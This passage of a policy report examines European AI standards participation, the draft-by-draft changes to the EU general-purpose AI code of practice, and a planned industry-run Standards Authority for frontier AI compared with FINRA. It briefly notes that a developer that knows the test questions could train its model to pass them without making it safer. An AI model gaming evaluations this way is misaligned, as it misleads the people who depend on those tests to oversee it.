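The study's publishers have interests of their own. The German AI Association, which presents it on its website as the *Study on European AI Standards*, represents AI companies. It produced the study with the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm that has led funding rounds for Mistral and Helsing. Kilian is on the association's board and also runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems and could gain customers from strict standards. The authors state their positions on the first page, and JTC 21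 does not require this much disclosure from its members. Companies that want a later deadline have a reason to give high cost estimates, though this does not make the study's estimates wrong.

### The price of reading and the price of joining

Kilian and colleagues put the average price of a standard at €100 to €300, so a company that bought all of the roughly 35 documents would pay between €3,500 and €10,500. That is a minor expense for a company that already expects to spend €100,000 a year on compliance. It matters more to a researcher or local charity that wants to check whether a standard protects people but has no budget to buy it.

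Since the EU court's 2024 ruling on toy standards, the Commission has had to release harmonised standards on request once they are cited in the Official Journal. ISO and IEC sued the Commission in December 2024 to defend their copyright. Supporting documents, such as those on terminology, do not become part of EU law in the same way, so a reader may still have to buy several texts to understand one free standard.

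Joining a national committee can also cost money. ETUC's *STAND Newsletter* (2024) reported that Belgian environmental, social and consumer groups had asked their economy minister to remove the barrier posed by the national standards body's membership fee. These committees decide how each country votes, so a group that can't afford to join its national committee has to rely on the Annex III organisations, which have no vote. In the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of the 14 member states that answered had no office or contact person to help small firms, consumers, unions or academics take part in national standards work.

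The public enquiry is open to non-members and is the cheapest way to take part, but it comes after the working group has settled most of the text.

Some countries are also barely represented. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the Copenhagen meeting, according to ETUC, so 12 of the 34 national members apparently sent nobody. Their standards bodies can still vote on the drafts, but without having heard the discussion. A country with a single delegate has a similar problem, since one person cannot follow five working groups. Companies with staff in several countries can fill some of these gaps, and a small standards body may welcome a volunteer who knows the subject, regardless of who employs them.

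### A comparison with the web

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the main standards for web pages, publishes the names and employers of its group members. Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025) could therefore count them in July 2024 for *Who shapes Web standards?* without searching LinkedIn.

They looked separately at W3C's chartered groups, which include all the groups that write standards and are open only to members, staff and invited experts. Half of the representatives in these groups came from 20 of the 397 organisations taking part. Across all groups, including those open to anyone, Google had 693 people, 7.8% of the total and about three times as many as Microsoft. Large companies supplied 69% of the representatives of W3C's member organisations.

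By comparison, no company had more than four of the 143 people on the JTC 21 list, or about 3%. That list was incomplete, unlike W3C's data, so the true gap may be smaller. But if the figures are roughly right, no single company is as prominent in JTC 21 as Google is in W3C. W3C publishes everyone's employer, which has let outsiders measure the imbalance but has not stopped a few companies from supplying most of the people.

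W3C has no interest categories to balance and gives each organisation one vote. Google's 693 people therefore have one vote between them, but they can follow many groups at once and make an opinion look widely shared. Xavier and colleagues suspect that the membership fee favours large organisations, because representation was much less concentrated in the groups that anyone can join. They also found that most organisations focus on one topic, which leaves room for smaller ones to influence less popular groups.

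In December 2025, the JTC 21 newsletter asked for more contributions to the standard on datasets. A charity with one good statistician could probably achieve more by working on that standard than by sending a generalist to all five working groups.

### Money, free texts, seats and votes

In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, recommends more funding, simpler access and easier public access to standards. Funding would probably help most, because the four organisations already have the right to attend but lack the people to do so.

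If ETUC had one person on the AI committee of every national standards body, each spending a tenth of their working time on it, it would need the equivalent of 3.4 full-time staff and €340,000 a year, nearly as much as its whole grant. Doing the same for all four organisations would cost €1.36 million a year, about a third of the €4.2 million they now receive for all standards work. The EU could afford this, but it would have to decide whether AI deserves the money more than machinery or medical devices. These groups' job includes criticising standards the Commission approves, and more Commission funding might make some of them more cautious.

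Private funding is another possibility. The European AI & Society Fund supported ANEC's event on the rights checklist. Google's philanthropic arm paid for a report by Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, which includes a plan for broadening participation in AI standards work. Two Microsoft employees were on its advisory group. The report discloses both ties, and its advice may be good, but consumer groups could hardly rely on funding from the companies they were trying to restrain.

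Training is a less expensive way to support participation. With EU support, the French standards body, AFNOR, is preparing training material for current and future members of JTC 21, and has asked people what keeps them from taking part. The material will help newcomers who have time but don't know the procedure, but it won't help those who lack the time.

Free access would help people check the standards and help companies apply them, but saving €200 on a document would persuade few of them to join a committee. Free drafts would be more useful than free final texts, since readers can still object to a draft. Kilian and colleagues propose an online portal where any company could read current drafts for free and send comments. The portal would suit charities just as well. The national bodies would lose some sales, and someone would have to answer the extra comments.

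Reserved seats would add little in the working groups, which the four organisations can already join without restriction. ECOS has the same right to take part as ANEC but evidently uses it less. Reserved seats would help more in the small drafting groups, where the rules favour people who are already active.

A vote would give the four organisations real bargaining power. Suppose each national body had one vote and a draft failed if more than a quarter of the votes were against it, as at ISO's enquiry stage. With 34 national bodies voting, nine noes would stop a draft. If the four organisations also had one vote each, it would take ten, so if all four voted no, they would need six national bodies to join them.

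But since 2022, EU law has allowed only the national bodies to decide on standards that the Commission requests. Lawmakers wanted to stop large companies, many of them from outside Europe, from voting directly at ETSI, and the rule also excludes unions and consumers. A fair argument for keeping it is that a German union can already help decide Germany's vote through DIN, so an ETUC vote would count its view twice. That argument is much weaker in countries where unions can't afford to join the national committee.

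### Do they want the same text?

People often treat small firms and civil society as one under-represented group, partly because both complain about large companies. They agree on some things. The firms that Kilian and colleagues interviewed didn't know what evidence would prove they had tested properly for bias, and ANEC also argued for clear requirements in EN 18286. A vague standard helps neither a start-up that can't afford lawyers nor a consumer trying to show that a company broke the rules.

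Small firms and consumer groups are less likely to agree on how much a standard should require. Suppose a draft says, "The provider shall compare error rates for every group that EU law protects and publish the results." A company with 15 employees that sells recruitment software might not have enough data on religion or disability, and legal limits might make it hard to collect more. It would probably ask for a shorter list of groups, or for permission to keep the results private. The consumer group ANEC would have good reason to oppose both changes, because a wrongly rejected applicant is harmed just as much when the software's maker is small. On this clause, the small company's natural ally would be a large developer that also doesn't want to publish its results.

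Kilian and colleagues recommended postponing the Act's deadlines, which would help firms that are not ready but leave people without the Act's protection for longer. Small firms also disagree with one another about regulation. Some established healthcare and legal technology companies thought it could make customers trust them, while younger companies saw it as an obstacle. Financial technology firms feared that very prescriptive rules would favour established institutions.

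On some subjects, ETUC wants no standard at all. In its slides, it objects to ISO projects on allocating staff and managing performance because it thinks employers and unions should negotiate these matters. The European Economic and Social Committee also does not want standards to cover working conditions and collective bargaining. For software that sets targets for warehouse workers, SBS might want a precise method that a small supplier could follow, while ETUC might want the standard to leave out the targets so that a union could bargain over them.

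## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, draft by draft

Between October 2024 and July 2025, thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They published three free drafts before the final text, with notes explaining many of the changes. Readers can therefore see which requirements became weaker or stronger, and sometimes who wanted the change. European standards committees meet in private, and reading their drafts usually costs money. Nobody outside JTC 21 can trace the changes to the first European AI standard in the same way.

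### A stand-in for European standards

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and to have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

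These duties applied from 2 August 2025, only a year after the Act came into force. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), lawmakers had added rather vague rules on general-purpose AI late in the negotiations, and standards bodies were not well placed to fill in the details in time. Lawmakers therefore called for a code of practice, which providers can use to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

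Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the duties in the Act apply to them either way. The benefit of signing is smaller than the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard gives. In the preamble to the drafts, signatories accept that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. If the Code wasn't ready or good enough by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write binding rules itself.

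### Thirteen authors and a thousand participants

The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament; and Marta Ziosi, whose interviews with standards experts appear in earlier sections. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, "including absence of financial interests", a condition that does not apply to the members of JTC 21.

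The chairs led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. Unlike members of a standards committee, the participants had no vote, and the chairs could decide what to write without consensus. The Commission and a board of national governments then assessed the finished Code. A company therefore had to persuade the chairs, or persuade governments and the Commission to put pressure on them, rather than seek extra seats or friendly delegations.

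Participants could comment in writing on each draft. The chairs received 427 submissions in an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Participants had only 14 days to comment on the first draft, 27 on the second (over Christmas) and 19 on the third. A company with a policy department could meet these deadlines more easily than a charity with one person following the whole process.

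The chairs added boxes to the second and third drafts explaining what they had changed and why, but they did not answer each submission publicly. The boxes attribute requests to "providers" or "some respondents" without naming an organisation, so participants usually could not tell whose argument was being answered.

Opportunities to speak were much less equal. Companies building general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs. Other participants attended working group meetings and crowded plenaries, where, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, they could neither unmute themselves nor post comments. They submitted questions beforehand through an app, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants but never got one,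 so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards.

### Three provisions in four versions

The table follows three provisions of the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. It compares the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) with the second draft, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the final text.

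| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six, including discrimination | Five, including discrimination | Four, without discrimination | The same four |
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts | Only for risks that the provider can't show to be no greater than those of existing models, or lacks the expertise to assess | For every systemic risk the provider identifies, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or safely derived from one | For every systemic risk the provider identifies, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one |
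| Deadline for the first incident report | "Without undue delay" | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days |
| Near misses | Report them | Reporting encouraged | Report them only alongside a serious incident | Report them only alongside a serious incident |
| Keeping incident records | No period given | 12 months | 36 months | 5 years |

#### The list of risks

The first draft listed six risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over autonomous models, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. In the second draft, the chairs merged automated research into loss of control, which shortened the list without removing a risk. In the third, they moved discrimination to a second list of risks "for potential consideration", alongside privacy and child sexual abuse material.

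The chairs pointed to the AI Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A simple program that sorts CVs can also reject women unfairly, so on a strict reading discrimination does not qualify. They added that other parts of the Act, and EU laws on data protection and online platforms, dealt better with such risks.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the chairs' reading of the Act was too narrow, noting that one of its recitals mentions harmful bias and discrimination. In the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), several groups added that the third draft departed from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which treats biased outputs as a well-established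 harm. Bengio chaired that report and one of the Code's working groups, though a different group was responsible for the risk list.

The definition also mentions a model's reach, which supports the critics' case. If 300 recruitment products run on one model, they may all share its bias, whereas a badly written CV sorter affects one employer. The second draft gave a similar example. The definition did not change between December and March, so the chairs must have changed how they read it or how much weight they gave to the people arguing for a narrower list.

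The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) does not return discrimination to the compulsory list, but its wording about other risks is clearer. Signatories must list the risks their model could pose, including risks to fundamental rights, analyse them and decide which are systemic. A company can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk, but only after completing these steps.

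#### Outside evaluation

The first draft's provisions on outside evaluation were the broadest and the vaguest. Signatories were to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted that the AI Act did not provide for such tests. The chairs left open who would count as an appropriate evaluator and when testing would be unnecessary.

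The second draft contained far more detail but a much weaker duty to use outside evaluators. According to the chairs, providers objected that there were too few qualified evaluators, that the tests could be an unnecessary burden, and that they might turn into a form of official approval before release. Other participants wanted compulsory testing. The chairs limited the duty to cases where a provider couldn't show that its model added no new risk, or lacked the expertise to assess it. If a provider looked in good faith for an evaluator and found none, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

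The third draft strengthened the duty again. The duty now covered every systemic risk the provider had identified, and the exemption for similar models had strict conditions. Suppose a company's existing model scores 40% on a test of hacking skills and its next one scores 43%. Under the second draft, the company could argue that the difference did not matter. Under the third, any higher score on a relevant state-of-the-art test ruled out the exemption. The final text allows only for a negligible margin of error.

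A company that releases a stronger model every few months will therefore rarely qualify for the exemption. The exemption is more useful to a company releasing a smaller version of a model it already sells. The third draft also required the provider to have enough information about the comparison model, and assumed this only for the provider's own models and fully open-source ones. A new company with no earlier models would find the exemption harder to use than a large developer with many.

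The third draft also defined an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, so a team from another department would not count. But the chairs confirmed that a provider could turn down an evaluator who refused to protect its trade secrets, even if that left nobody qualified to do the work. Evaluators generally have good reason to accept confidentiality, but a company could ask for terms so strict that most would refuse.

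The London-based Ada Lovelace Institute described the third draft as "considerably diluted" compared with the first, but acknowledged that the new draft made outside assessment harder to avoid.

#### Incident reporting

Incident reporting rules became stricter with almost every version, with near misses as the main exception. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write software for shutting down a water plant, and an engineer stops the attack just before it works. Under the first draft, the provider had to report this to the AI Office if the incident originated from its model. The second draft only encouraged a report. Under the third draft and the final text, the provider reports near misses only as background to a serious incident that did happen, so it would not have to report this one.

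Under the second draft, signatories were also to concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify, such as deaths and damage to infrastructure, and the examples left out violations of fundamental rights. After several participants objected, the chairs dropped this passage and adapted the reporting rules that the AI Act sets for high-risk systems. A provider now has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for a violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

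The chairs wrote that participants broadly agreed that reporting was important, and several had asked for records to be kept longer. Reporting costs a company much less than an outside evaluation and does not delay a release, which may be why this provision met so little resistance.

### The claim of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published their investigation on 30 April 2025, while the chairs were working on the final text. They concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" and had used them to weaken the Code. They drew on interviews, some anonymous, and on confidential lobby papers.

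The chairs listed the provider workshops in every draft, so their existence is not in dispute. The reported list of invited organisations included fifteen US companies, nearly half the total, which implies a little over 30 invitations. The AI Office had approved almost 400 organisations in total, so more than nine in ten could not attend. The investigators' sources said that the other participants never received the workshop minutes, despite a promise to share them. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the human rights group Article 19 recalled that officials there said only minor changes were still possible.

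In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Other organisations did heavily outnumber them, but a workshop where 30 companies can answer the chairs directly gives those companies much more influence than a place in a plenary with hundreds of muted participants.

There is a reasonable case for separate meetings. The Code applies only to model providers, they know what a test costs, and the chairs needed to find out which measures were feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. But these reasons do not explain why the other participants couldn't read the minutes.

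The investigators also examined the consultants the Commission hired to support the drafting: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies. Wavestone helps French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, Intellera belongs to Accenture, a partner of several model providers, and the Centre has Apple, Google and Meta among its paying members. Sources said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A summary could play down an argument without anyone noticing, but nobody has shown that this happened. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. Kroet (2025) reported in June, in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, that campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman.

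The Commission and the AI Office had not answered the investigators' questions by publication. However, the Commission had announced in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* that the last round would include workshops for civil society as well as providers. In the drafts, the chairs described themselves as independent and said they were looking for compromises between providers and civil society. Their notes confirm pressure from both sides, but don't show how much of it came through the workshops.

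A second complaint, made in June by Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, was that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. Fortuna reported that the US government had also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. The chairs published no draft between 11 March and 10 July, and comments had closed on 30 March, so the public could not follow the changes for more than three months. The three provisions in the table were about as strict after that period as before it, or slightly stricter, so if the late lobbying succeeded, it must have affected other passages.

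### Did companies get what they asked for?

The most striking match between a request and a change concerns discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. Both companies used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved to the optional list, and the third draft moved it there.

The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated or copied from the same source, such as a trade association. It does not show that the chairs acted on their request. Governments received the papers and their representatives met the chairs, so the request could have reached the chairs that way. But in the second draft, in December, the AI Office had already noted that parts of the risk list might belong in its own guidelines, which suggests it had doubts about the list. A careful lawyer could also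 reach the strict reading of the law independently of Google. Comparing the papers with the written comments in all 336 submissions would show how many others had made the same argument.

There is better evidence that providers influenced a less noticed change. The first draft required them to send the AI Office a safety report before putting a model on the market. The second required the report only "by the time" of release and encouraged providers to send it two weeks earlier. Both drafts are public, and the chairs explained that they made the change because providers feared an earlier deadline might look like a requirement for approval.

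The request had some merit, because the AI Act does not require approval before release. But the change means the AI Office may first read about a danger on the day the public gets access to the model.

Companies also wanted different things. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public library of AI models, commented on the third draft in *EU AI Act* and criticised the chairs for weakening the Code. It regretted that they no longer encouraged larger providers to share their evaluations, and it called the general transparency commitments "severely diminished". Hugging Face benefits when others publish their methods, much as Google benefits from a short list of compulsory risks. It had been invited to the provider workshops, so an invitation did not guarantee that a company would get what it wanted.

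Groups without access may also have influenced the code. The third draft had asked for a public call lasting at least two weeks. In the last round, the Berlin think tank interface proposed that providers should be able to skip outside assessment only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. The final text gives a call open for 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of a sufficient search. The timing is consistent with interface's influence, but the chairs may have arrived at the figure independently, and they kept the exemption for similar models, which interface's proposal would have removed. If timing is enough to prove that Google changed the risk list, it is also enough to prove that interface changed the search period.

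Corporate Europe Observatory describes the move from the second draft to the third as a general shift from obligations to encouragements. This fits the copyright chapter, where a duty to check other people's datasets became a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". It fits safety less well, because outside evaluation and incident reporting became stricter. But the third draft committed signatories to publishing their safety frameworks and model reports only where this was necessary to assess or reduce risks, although the chairs acknowledged that companies already commonly published such documents.

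### Who signed

The chairs had to consider whether companies would accept the Code, a question that a standards committee can often ignore. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if providers did not sign it, so the drafters wanted to offer them enough to get them to sign. Early in 2025, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. Threats like these can lead drafters to weaken a text even if companies never carry them out.

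The European Commission (2025) published its list of signatories at the start of August. It includes Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral, along with some much smaller firms.

Meta refused to sign on 18 July, eight days after the Code was published. It argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, the same objection Google and Microsoft had made in their lobby papers before signing. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show that it complies in some other way.

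Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. It said that the copyright provisions went too far. Because the Code has separate chapters, xAI could openly sign only part of it, whereas a company that follows most of a standard cannot claim to conform to it. The public could see which duties xAI objected to, but the company could also leave out the chapter that authors and publishers cared about most.

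### Since August 2026

The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year, and it had promised to work with signatories trying in good faith to put the Code into practice. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has said that for signatories it will focus on checking whether they follow the Code, and that it may take their commitments into account when setting fines. Companies that did not sign can expect more requests for information. The Code therefore influences enforcement even though it is voluntary, and a softer clause gives a signatory more room to argue that it has done enough.

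Outsiders can follow how the Code was drafted much more easily than how it is used. Signatories send their safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports to the AI Office, which must protect confidential information. The public mostly sees the summaries that companies choose to publish. An outsider cannot tell, for example, whether a provider has met the Code's ten-day deadline for reporting a death.

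The Code also leaves providers considerable discretion over how to comply, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. For example, a signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as a company does under ISO/IEC 42001, but the AI Office can question those criteria.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers and suggested that it could shape expectations outside Europe. The Code is meant to be temporary. Once a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, providers will be able to rely on that instead, and arguments over wording will move from published drafts to a standards committee.

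## The plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for their own standards body

Companies did not choose the experts who wrote the EU's code of practice, though they could lobby them. In 2026 three of the code's signatories, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, began planning to found their own standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

### From the G7 summit to a private plan

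On 17 June 2026 the heads of several AI companies joined the G7 leaders in Evian, France. At the meeting, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies, according to *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

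The companies had a new reason to want fixed rules. That month the Trump administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. Anthropic had no procedure to follow and spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch its next model only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

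In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a full proposal published on 14 July, Hassabis suggested copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI industry would provide most of the funding. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured a stricter system, in which a federal agency modelled on the aviation regulator could block releases from its first day.

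Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that would put the SEC in charge. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists supporters including Microsoft's chief executive and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has usually opposed regulation.

The White House plan then stalled. The fullest public account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Officials had drafted an executive order, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further. If the unnamed sources are right, a body without government oversight was the three companies' second choice.

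OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead on their own and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

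### Where the plan stood in December

On 5 December 2026 the Standards Authority was still a plan. Some news aggregators have reported a launch, but the three companies have not announced one. OpenAI has confirmed the joint work. The name, the launch date and the list of functions come from a report by The Information that cites anonymous sources, and later articles mostly repeat it. Stan (2026) says in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that her publication had not verified the report.

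A second project has meanwhile moved faster. On 29 September Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to oversee this, hire an outsider to assess it, and have an independent committee of its board read the results. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce them.

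The accord also commits the companies to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Meta and Nvidia, whose chiefs had opposed the executive order, therefore now belong to a group that is supposed to write standards. The companies haven't explained how those meetings relate to the Standards Authority. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, about a White House meeting on 3 December, doesn't mention the Authority. It reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The Authority is meant to set qualifications for auditors, but each company will probably choose its first auditor before those qualifications exist.

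### What it would standardise

The Authority would work on outside testing of models before release, how developers report safety and security incidents, and the qualifications of auditors. 李 adds that it would spell out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises.

Hassabis's essay gives the most detail on testing, though the Authority need not follow it. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model above a certain score would count as a frontier model. It would update its tests perhaps every three months. Developers would help design the tests at first, but the body would later write tests in secret, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them without making it any safer.

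Under the essay's proposal, developers would share a model "up to 30 days before release". Kahn describes the same proposal as "at least 30 days". A company that shared its model two days before release would comply with the essay's wording but not with Kahn's. If the Authority adopts the essay's wording, evaluators may have little time to find a problem.

The three founders already accept the EU's code, which sets fixed deadlines for incident reports. Using the same deadlines in the United States would save them work. They could also adopt looser rules there, where the reports would go to their own body.

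The rules on who can be an auditor could matter most for competition. If the Authority required a lead auditor to have spent three years working on frontier models, nearly everyone who qualified would be a current or former employee of the companies they audited. University researchers and most security firms would not qualify.

The working group has not settled who can join the Authority or whether it will run tests itself. The US Commerce Department's testing centre already runs some, and members of the group disagree about how the two would divide the work. Stan found no description of any enforcement powers, and no published document explains how members would vote. The only funding proposal is Hassabis's suggestion that industry should pay most of the cost.

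The working group has discussed names for the top posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached some of these people, 李 reports, so the list mainly shows who is choosing. It also shows how few experts are independent of the field they would oversee. METR evaluates frontier models, so Barnes would have a stake in the rules for evaluators.

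Membership will depend heavily on where the Authority sets its threshold. The working group does not expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round. In a hypothetical example, the three founders' best models score 91, 88 and 85 on the Authority's benchmarks, and a fourth company's model scores 78. With a threshold of 80, the fourth company avoids the cost of testing. But it also misses the frontier label, which Hassabis told Axios would carry prestige, and it can't offer a tested model if hospitals start asking for one. With a threshold of 75 it can, but it has to pay for the tests and follow rules it did not write.

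### How it differs from the Frontier Model Forum

The three companies already have a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members fund it and sit on its board. The Forum publishes reports and supports safety research, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. It does not certify anyone, and a member that ignores its reports faces no penalty.

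The Authority would go further by taking part in testing or by approving the testers. It could also leave out Forum members that do not want this, such as Meta. The Forum's experience suggests that a new body might appeal to the most willing companies because a group that needs all its members to agree tends to publish what the least willing one accepts.

According to 李, one person involved in the Forum's work was sceptical because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another institution. One could judge whether the Authority is needed by asking which of the Authority's planned tasks the Forum, now three years old, tried to do and why it failed. Neither the Forum nor its founders have published an answer.

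### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Hassabis's comparison is based on these features, but most of FINRA's power comes from federal law, which generally requires firms to join if they want to sell securities to the American public.

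New FINRA rules usually start with FINRA's staff and with committees that include people from member firms. After FINRA's board approves a proposal, the SEC publishes it and anyone may comment. The SEC normally has 45 days to approve or reject it, though it can take up to 240. Some routine changes, such as fee changes, take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative, inspect FINRA, and hear appeals from firms that FINRA has punished.

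On FINRA's board, governors from outside the industry must outnumber industry governors. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, and the by-laws reserve three of those seats for small firms and three for large ones. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, warns that a formal majority is not enough, because the outside governors' own interests can shift over time. It also compares industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which charged the issuers whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

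| | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority, as reported | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers that choose to join | Undecided | Almost every firm selling securities to the US public |
| Who pays | Members | Probably the industry | Members |
| Board | Member companies | Undecided; Hassabis wanted an independent majority | Outsiders outnumber industry |
| Penalties | None | Not set out | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
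| Government control | None | None planned | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals |

The companies could still add an independent board to the plan, but they can't on their own make membership compulsory, have an agency approve the rules, or create a right of appeal to a public authority. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that even FINRA probably may not expel a firm before the SEC can review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body can use unsupervised. If Congress made the Authority's tests compulsory, it would almost certainly have to have a public agency oversee the Authority.

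Kahn goes too far in writing that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal power to oversee self-regulatory organisations. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for instance, approves reliability standards that a private organisation writes for the power grid, and grid companies that break them can face fines. Those standards are technical and concern public safety, so the grid may be a better model for AI than stockbroking.

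FINRA's critics think it is too lenient even though the SEC oversees it. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, who said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than full compliance. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. The consultancy SLCG found at least 13 firms that deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that sue brokers, so it has reason to look for offenders, but it worked from public records that others can check.

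The Authority's founders would have influence over it through its funding, whoever sat on its board. If it had a budget of $80 million a year and the three companies paid equal shares, any one of them could remove almost $27 million a year by leaving. Nguyen and colleagues propose that only money from outside the industry should fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing equipment and commit for several years to providing both money and access to their models. This would protect the wording of the standards better than independent directors alone, but it would require a funder outside the industry.

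### Speed, expertise and the objections

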